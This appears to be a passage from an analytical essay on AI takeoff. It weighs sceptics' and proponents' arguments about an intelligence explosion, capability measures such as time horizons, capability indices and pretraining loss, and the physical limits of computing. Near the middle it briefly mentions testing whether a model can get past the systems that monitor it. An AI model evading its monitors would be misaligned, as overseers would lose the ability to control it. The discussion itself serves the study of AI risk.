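Chollet next argues that a mind depends on its body, upbringing and culture. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human intelligence, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Improving the brain alone would then be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot, or that getting it takes years. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned without human games and surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

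AlphaGo Zero is an impressive example, but Go is an unusually convenient subject. The rules never change, nobody disputes who won, and a program can play millions of games cheaply. To find out whether a new training method works on the largest models, an AI may have to train one, which takes months and a great deal of money. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture, but it doesn't show how fast an AI doing research could gain the experience it needs.

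Chollet also argues that if brains determined what people can achieve, those with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all very similar, and that Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. The same reasoning, applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, would lead to the false conclusion that nobody could walk on the Moon. We find this convincing as a reply. Human ability varies too little to be good evidence, in either direction, about what a very different kind of mind could do.

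Chollet argues that civilisation as a whole builds AI, over a very long time, so a single AI could not create its superior any more than a single person could. Yudkowsky points to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online under the lead of four chess masters. Large groups of people can be surprisingly weak, presumably because speech conveys thoughts so slowly, so a single AI might not need to match their combined brainpower to outdo them.

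Chollet's last main argument is that self-improving systems already exist. Robots help make better robots, investors reinvest their profits, and science builds on earlier science. He thinks bottlenecks always appear in such systems, and progress is linear or S-shaped. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck, because people find ways around them. He adds that some feedback loops are much faster than others, with a nuclear chain reaction as an extreme case.

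Economic growth refutes the claim that no self-improving system can grow exponentially, but not Chollet's claim about science, because the numbers of workers, machines and researchers have also kept growing. And an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double, which is too slow to be a model for a fast takeoff.

The two men disagree less about science itself than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human institutions, without giving evidence, and people's inability to copy what they know into a newborn's brain, a problem AI does not have. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers for their experiments, progress would speed up about fiftyfold.

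### Thorstad on unsupported assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more cautiously than Chollet. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Good had only asserted that an explosion would follow, so Thorstad concentrates on two philosophers who gave reasons, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

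Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and is not evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right to us.

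Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets singular growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He assumes this because Moore's law and better software have together doubled the capacity of computers about every 18 months, supposedly with constant effort.

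Thorstad points out that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going was not constant, but rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also points out that growth in the number of transistors is not the same as growth in intelligence. In computer chess, exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains, and the same pattern holds for Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

The first correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it appears to. Doubling transistor counts took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it added more than a million times as many transistors. The effort per added transistor, which is the kind of quantity Bostrom's definition uses, had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 50,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistor counts, growth in Bostrom's model would still be singular. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends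 on the second correction, which is much stronger, although how strong depends on the measure of performance.

Thorstad's general reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, no matter who is fishing, so replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

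Chips are a very different case, though Thorstad uses them to make the same point. An 18-fold rise in effort is just over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the same period, so each doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of transistor counts. Research kept getting harder, but if each doubling of transistor counts had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown far faster than the difficulty. Thorstad notes that diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. The disagreement is about how much AI could supply, which the pond comparison doesn't settle.

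Thorstad's arguments don't show that the explosion won't happen. He writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but elsewhere he says only that his arguments put the burden of proof on its defenders. If Chalmers and Bostrom argued badly for rapid growth, that removes two reasons to expect it but doesn't give us a reason to expect slow growth. To conclude that the hypothesis is improbable and not just unsupported, Thorstad relies on the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is reasonable for growth that continues until machines are as far above people as people are above mice. A fast takeoff is a less extraordinary claim, since it requires growth only until AI far exceeds the best humans.

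*Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) similarly separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. In the Into AI Safety interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complains that people retreat to weaker versions when challenged. They may well do so, but the weaker version still needs an answer.

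### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI already improves AI but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he lists three requirements for an intelligence explosion, all of which he thinks friction undermines. The self-improvement loop must be closed, so that models produce better models without help. It must amplify itself, so that each improvement is larger than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency.

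Part of the friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but a leading model has to do many things well at once. According to Lambert, more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. When he was a doctoral student, he recalls, people were excited about AutoML, a field that promised to automate model design, but it never changed his job.

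Lambert considers the limits on parallel work the biggest problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas, so more agents bring more repetition. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem as human ones.

He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't be, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

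1 / (1 − p + p/n).

| Share of the work that agents can divide up | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 98% | 8.5× | 34× | 48× | 50× |

Thorstad uses the 90% case to show how a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, but that case would still allow the steady tenfold speed-up that Ord describes. Yudkowsky's guess that researchers who think a thousand times faster would speed up progress fiftyfold implies that about 2% of the work can't be sped up. Yudkowsky and Lambert could therefore agree on the formula but disagree about the percentage. The percentage may also fall as AI learns to plan experiments or assign tasks, because it then takes over some of the work that previously limited the speed-up.

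Amdahl's law overstates the gain from adding agents in one respect, because it assumes that they never duplicate each other's work. Commenters on Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper argued about this. Kirk-Giannini imagined a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that could copy her. A laboratory that hires more people has to accept increasingly weak candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain for a new subject. One commenter replied that a company of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone shared the same blind spots. Both effects are real, and the groupthink presumably gets worse as the number of copies grows.

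More researchers also can't always make up for a lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard model of research for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Kasparov's chess win over a team of thousands is similar evidence. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely if it relies on ever more copies of a mediocre AI researcher. It's less of a problem if each generation is also more able than the last, since one better researcher may be worth more than a thousand extra copies.

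Lambert's remaining source of friction is that people decide who gets computing power worth billions of dollars, and he doubts that a company would hand all of it to AI systems. Such reluctance could slow progress considerably, but it is a choice companies could reverse, for example if a competitor handed over its computing power first.

He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, though with very large steps. He even thinks AI may soon be able to replace most remote workers. His account of the friction is the most concrete of any these sceptics offer, because he describes work he knows first-hand. He does not give a figure for how much research is lost to the friction, or for how fast that loss grows as agents improve.

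### What would exclude a fast takeoff

Growing difficulty alone does not slow the loop. If each doubling of AI efficiency takes 50% more research than the last, the next doubling still comes sooner as long as the useful work that AI researchers do rises by more than 50%.

Allen and Thorstad give good reasons to think that research gets harder, and Lambert gives good reasons to think that extra agents waste effort. Few defenders of an explosion need to deny either claim. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion requires self-improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Walsh comes closest to addressing this comparison when he suggests that the problems may get harder faster than AI gets better. Naam, in a passage that Gwern quotes, expresses this idea as a formula in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises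 with the square of its intelligence. But good measurements for leading AI systems are hard to get, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges.

Diminishing returns to research don't by themselves rule out a fast takeoff. Sceptics have to show that returns diminish faster than AI research effort grows, and that this slows the feedback loop before it produces superintelligence.

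## Whether the shape of the curve depends on the measure

Whether returns diminish can depend on the unit used to measure them. Walsh, who expects diminishing returns to prevent an intelligence explosion, raises this problem himself but calls it a "quibble". Intelligence that grows exponentially on one scale grows linearly on a logarithmic scale. He then assumes that some reasonable scale exists, without discussing the problem further.

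A lot depends on that assumption, even in his own example of halving gains. The levels 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 approach a ceiling of 2. Dividing 1 by each system's remaining distance from the ceiling gives scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth with no ceiling. Engineers use both kinds of measure. If the ceiling stands for perfect accuracy, the first series tracks how often a system is right and the second tracks how long it runs between mistakes.

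Researchers use several scales for AI, even if intelligence itself has none, and some facts about growth are the same on all of them.

### Chess ratings and odds

In chess, a player's lead in Elo rating converts into odds:

odds = 10<sup>lead/400</sup>

The odds here are the points a player can expect to win divided by the points they can expect to lose, with a draw counting as half a point each. Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year and always plays the same opponent, who never improves:

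| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, while the odds grow exponentially, by a third every year. The share of points follows an S-curve, so someone who saw only the match results would probably infer a breakthrough around year 16 and then a plateau.

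Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength. Papers sometimes claim that chess AI, unlike AI in other fields, has improved only linearly, but they could just as well call the same improvement exponential.

This weakens the sceptics' argument from chess, though it doesn't destroy it. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 rating points, it also raises the odds by 33%. Doubling the odds then takes about five times the computing power, which is a poor return but much better than a logarithmic one. The Princeton post on chess predicted growth barely faster than linear because it assumed that a machine's speed at designing machines follows the logarithm of its intelligence. We can't learn from chess whether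 research speed follows the rating, the odds or something else. But the computing power needed to go from beating club players to beating the world champion is the same whichever scale we use.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

Let A be some measure of capability and B its logarithm. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly. If A grows doubly exponentially, B grows only exponentially, so whether growth is super-exponential can also depend on the scale. Changing the scale can even turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. Ord mentions a score that rises as the tenth power of time. In years 1 to 4 it would be 1, 1,024, 59,049 and about a million, so it gains more every year. Its natural logarithm gains less every year, rising by 6.9, then 4.1, then 2.9.

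Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of measure. The quantity 1/(1 − t) grows without bound as t approaches 1, and so does its logarithm, although the logarithm is far smaller (13.8 when the quantity is a million). Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Growth is therefore singular on both of two similar measures or on neither.

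The result fails if one of the measures has a maximum. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. At first it makes one mistake in every 10 tasks, after five months one in 20, and after nine months one in 100. After ten months it makes no mistakes, so the average time between failures is infinite, even though accuracy has kept rising at the same rate. Ord compares this to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description. Physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates.

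An abrupt change of pace also remains when the measure is rescaled. If progress on one measure suddenly becomes three times as fast, it does so on any smooth rescaling of that measure, because the rescaling stretches the curve by the same amount just before and just after the break. Rescaling can change the size of a gradual acceleration, because it can stretch the beginning and the end by different amounts.

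### Three measures in use

The capability index combines results from many benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, it relies on item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing people who took different exams. Models therefore don't all need to take the same tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

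1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software then finds the values that best reproduce the actual results.

The odds that a model answers a question correctly are e<sup>a(θ − b)</sup>, where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how quickly the odds rise with ability. This is essentially Elo with questions as the opponents. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds on a given question by a fixed factor, so when an index like this rises in a straight line, as Epoch AI's has since late 2024, the odds of answering that question correctly grow exponentially.

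Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling without a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. This seems right for the index. Its steps are equal only because the formula makes them equal. Someone could stretch the ability scale unevenly, change the formula to compensate, and predict the same test results.

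The time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the length of the task, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. The method is much like the one used for the index, except that it uses human working time as the measure of difficulty.

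Each doubling of the time horizon need not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If both gains took equally long, the difficulty of the tasks models could do rose at an increasing rate while the doubling time stayed constant.

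The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. Part of the difference comes from the smaller selection of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably differ in difficulty from the old ones and so show a slightly different trend.

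Pretraining loss comes from an earlier stage of a model's development, when a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model always gives the right fragment a 50% chance, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats better prediction as the source of the intelligence that other training methods harness (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He also notes that prediction is equivalent to compression, since a better predictor can store the same text in less space.

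The three measures give quite different meanings to the same words:

| Measure | Zero | A doubling | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | an arbitrary point, like 0°C | nothing in particular | every question of the kinds tested answered correctly, every time |
| Time horizon | less than an even chance even on the shortest tasks | an even chance on tasks that take people twice as long | tasks of the kinds tested completed every time, whatever their length |
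| Pretraining loss | every fragment predicted with certainty | a worse model, which needs twice the space to store a text | something happened that the model had called impossible |

Epoch AI set its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Different anchor scores would have given a different percentage gap, so the 15% difference doesn't measure how much more able GPT-5 is.

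In practice, loss has a floor above zero, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, can't be predicted from the words before it. Nobody knows where that floor is. This makes loss a bounded measure in Ord's sense. Even if some other ability grew to infinity, loss would only get closer to its floor.

An infinite time horizon would also be less impressive than it sounds. Ord compares the time horizon to the time between failures, so a system that never failed at the computer work METR tests would have an infinite one. That system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder work of the same kind with far less computing power. A longer horizon would not necessarily shorten the generation time of self-improvement, because it measures the length of tasks, not how fast the model does them.

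### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up and which kind of curve described it best. It used four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers tried eight curves on each:

- **Straight lines.** One was a single line. Another allowed a break in the slope wherever the data favoured one, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and all others.
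- **Smooth curves that bend upwards.** These were a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential.
- **A hyperbola.** This is the singular case.

The researchers plotted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on their chart means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it grows doubly exponentially.

A curve with more adjustable parameters can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the capability index, the researchers first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added the next result and repeated the process. The main comparison used the errors over the following six months. They also checked whether leaving out single results or blocks of data changed which curve ranked first.

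Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. The pair of separate lines described them best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

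The law of growth remained unsettled, because for each individual measure several upward-bending curves forecast about as well as the winning pair of straight lines. This is expected with only a few years of data, since the curves differ mostly in later years. The pair of lines describes a change of method that happened once, so it is hardly a law of growth. Progress will keep speeding up if another such change comes every two years, and will continue in a straight line if none does.

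The estimated speed-up also varies with the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and progress on the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. If the index and the horizon measured the same ability, the acceleration should have the same date and size on both. The mismatch may be noise, since few models set a record in any half-year. It may also mean that the two measures track partly different abilities.

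All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics problems. Developers have concentrated on these subjects because a program can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding correct results). Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR's next update tried to address that problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined public models for abilities that matter in AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

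Measured by time horizon, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. The January set of tasks gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but both the tasks and the models have changed, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

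Models did worse when the work required judgement. In one test they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

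The test of designing evaluations is probably more informative about fast takeoff, because designing evaluations is part of AI research. If models can carry out a week of well-specified work but can't tell which work is worth doing, people still have to choose the projects. But a test that every model fails gives no growth rate, so it can't show whether models are improving quickly towards a first useful design or hardly at all.

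Measurement is getting harder partly because tests have too few tasks that are still difficult for models. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the results can show that its horizon is long, but not how long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that as of March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

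New tasks of the right length are expensive because someone has to do them to measure how long they take. In METR's January set, 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured the human time for only five of them and estimated the rest. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or grew tenfold per year, it would go from a working week in November 2026 to about 16 weeks in early 2028. After that, a person would need longer to complete a task at the horizon than the horizon would take to double.

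Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. An error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled testers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true horizon would have grown even faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

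Data on real work poses a more serious challenge to the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which converts capability index scores into time horizons. But Naam also reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, tests and real work will give different doubling times, which they would not if the gap were constant.

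### Pachocki and Kaplan on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models. He wanted developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss and to cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the published losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

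If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Hardly anyone would guess from those percentages that the last increase led to groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

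Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three drawbacks of loss as a basis for limits. The most important one here is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the capability index:

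| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points on the index but have almost the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

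Loss and the index disagree more deeply than Elo and odds do. Elo and odds always rank players in the same order, so one is a stretched version of the other. Loss ranks GPT-4.5 above o3 and the index ranks it below, so stretching one scale cannot turn it into the other.

The two measures also give different histories. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, date the acceleration to February 2026, when the loss went from falling about 0.022 a year to falling 0.156, roughly seven times as fast. Measured by loss, AI barely improved during the years when the capability index was accelerating.

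Using perplexity in place of its logarithm would barely change the sevenfold figure, because the losses cover a narrow range. But the data could be at fault. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, and it admits that the sample is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures account for that.

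Kaplan's evidence against using loss as the only measure is convincing, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Loss also has an advantage over benchmarks, because a test of prediction stays hard even for good models. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. For pacing AI development, according to Faisal, Kaplan would rather combine a capability index with two other checks. One would test whether a model can get past the systems that monitor it, and the other would track how much AI is speeding up AI research.

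### Claims that need no agreed scale

A change of scale relabels the levels AI passes but does not change when it passes them. Fast takeoff is therefore testable if people define its start and end by what a system can do, preferably before any system can do it. Claims about generation time are also testable, since developers can look up how many months passed between one model and its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to judge how much AI speeds up research at one company. Measuring that speedup means comparing how long the same work takes with and without AI.

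It is harder to tell whether progress is speeding up. If models pass milestones at shorter and shorter intervals, they may be accelerating, or whoever chose the milestones may have put the later ones closer together. A sharp break is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the milestones are spaced, though it may show up on one kind of measure and not on another.

Algorithmic efficiency avoids much of the difficulty because it is measured in operations, a physical unit. If reaching a certain score takes a sixth as many operations as it did a year ago, that ratio is the same however the score is scaled. Researchers can therefore ask whether doubling research effort doubles efficiency without first settling what intelligence is, though the answer may depend on the score they choose. A system can also become more efficient without gaining an ability it lacks. Ord points out that even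 with unlimited computing power, current systems might remain weak wherever there is no clean way to rate their answers.

By contrast, if growth is singular on one measure, it is singular on every similar measure, but no finite stretch of data can establish that it is.

Nobody can test claims such as "intelligence will grow exponentially" or "each gain in intelligence will be smaller than the last" until whoever makes them names a measure. It is then reasonable to ask for the result on a second measure too. For OpenAI's models between 2023 and late 2025, pretraining loss would have supported the sceptics, while the capability index would have supported their opponents.

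## Whether physical or definitional limits on intelligence are near

Exponential growth in a finite world has to end, whichever measure people choose. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, bases its case against fast takeoff on this. Bacteria, for example, multiply exponentially only until they reach the side of the dish. The author expects AI to run into limits on computing power, algorithms, data, experiments and the predictability of the world, and points out that any one of these could end exponential growth.

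That is true, but it doesn't show where the growth ends. A fast takeoff only requires AI to improve until it far exceeds the best humans. The author recognises this and puts the limit at the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". One reader replied that growth would probably follow an S-curve but level off far above the human level.

### What early growth reveals about a ceiling

The simplest equation for an S-curve is

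dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. The part in brackets acts as a brake. At 1% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is only 1% lower than it was at the start, and at half the ceiling it has halved. The quantities in this table all start at 1 and roughly double every year at first:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of one million | No ceiling |
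|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31.9 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 7,662 | 31,728 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 100 | 9,906 | 511,856 | 1,048,576 |

After five years, the quantities with ceilings of 10,000 and one million differ by 0.3%, which is too little to notice in most real data. We can therefore use steady growth to rule out a ceiling just above the present level, but not to determine whether the ceiling is a hundred or a million times higher. Real limits can also take effect more abruptly than this equation implies. A system that depends on a fixed stock of data might improve at full speed until the data runs out. To find out how high the ceiling is, we have to look at the limits themselves.

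### The limits of physics

The most distant limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to a clearly different one, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass, which could perform at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

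Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second. Even if each of those counts as thousands of logical operations, reaching Lloyd's limit would take more than 100 further doublings, or over two centuries at the pace of Moore's law. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds a thousand times tighter for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing, which removes at most 30 doublings. Lloyd did not claim that such a machine could be built, and engineering limits may be much tighter.

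Another limit concerns energy. When a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere. Unless it moves to another part of the machine, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, that is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A machine running on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, uses 20 joules per second. It can therefore erase at most

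20 ÷ (2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.

Today's chips constantly erase bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the record of which one is lost. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that chips would run into Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. But the limit applies only to erasure. A NOT gate erases nothing, because its input can be worked out from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps like this, so in principle arithmetic has no minimum energy requirement.

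Nobody has turned reversible computing into a practical rival to ordinary chips, and few people have tried. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works in the field, estimated that it had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

### How far present chips can improve

Ordinary chips will stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors, by adding up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors and charge the wires between them. A transistor has to use perhaps 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum per switch to be reliable, and even a 4-bit multiplication takes 30 to 3,000 switches. The wires are harder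 to improve because their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in decades.

Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. GPUs have doubled their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years at that pace. The estimate excludes reversible, analogue and optical computing, as well as chips that compute inside their memory.

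A 200-fold gain is small compared with what some forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume. If AI needed a millionfold improvement in hardware efficiency, present technology could not deliver it. But this limit applies only to computation per joule. Developers can also use more energy, and better algorithms can do more with each operation.

### Comparing chips with the brain

Brains give some idea of how much computation human-level intelligence takes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed. He warns that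 neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

With 20 watts to spend, the comparison looks like this:

| What 20 watts supports | Amount per second |
|---|---|
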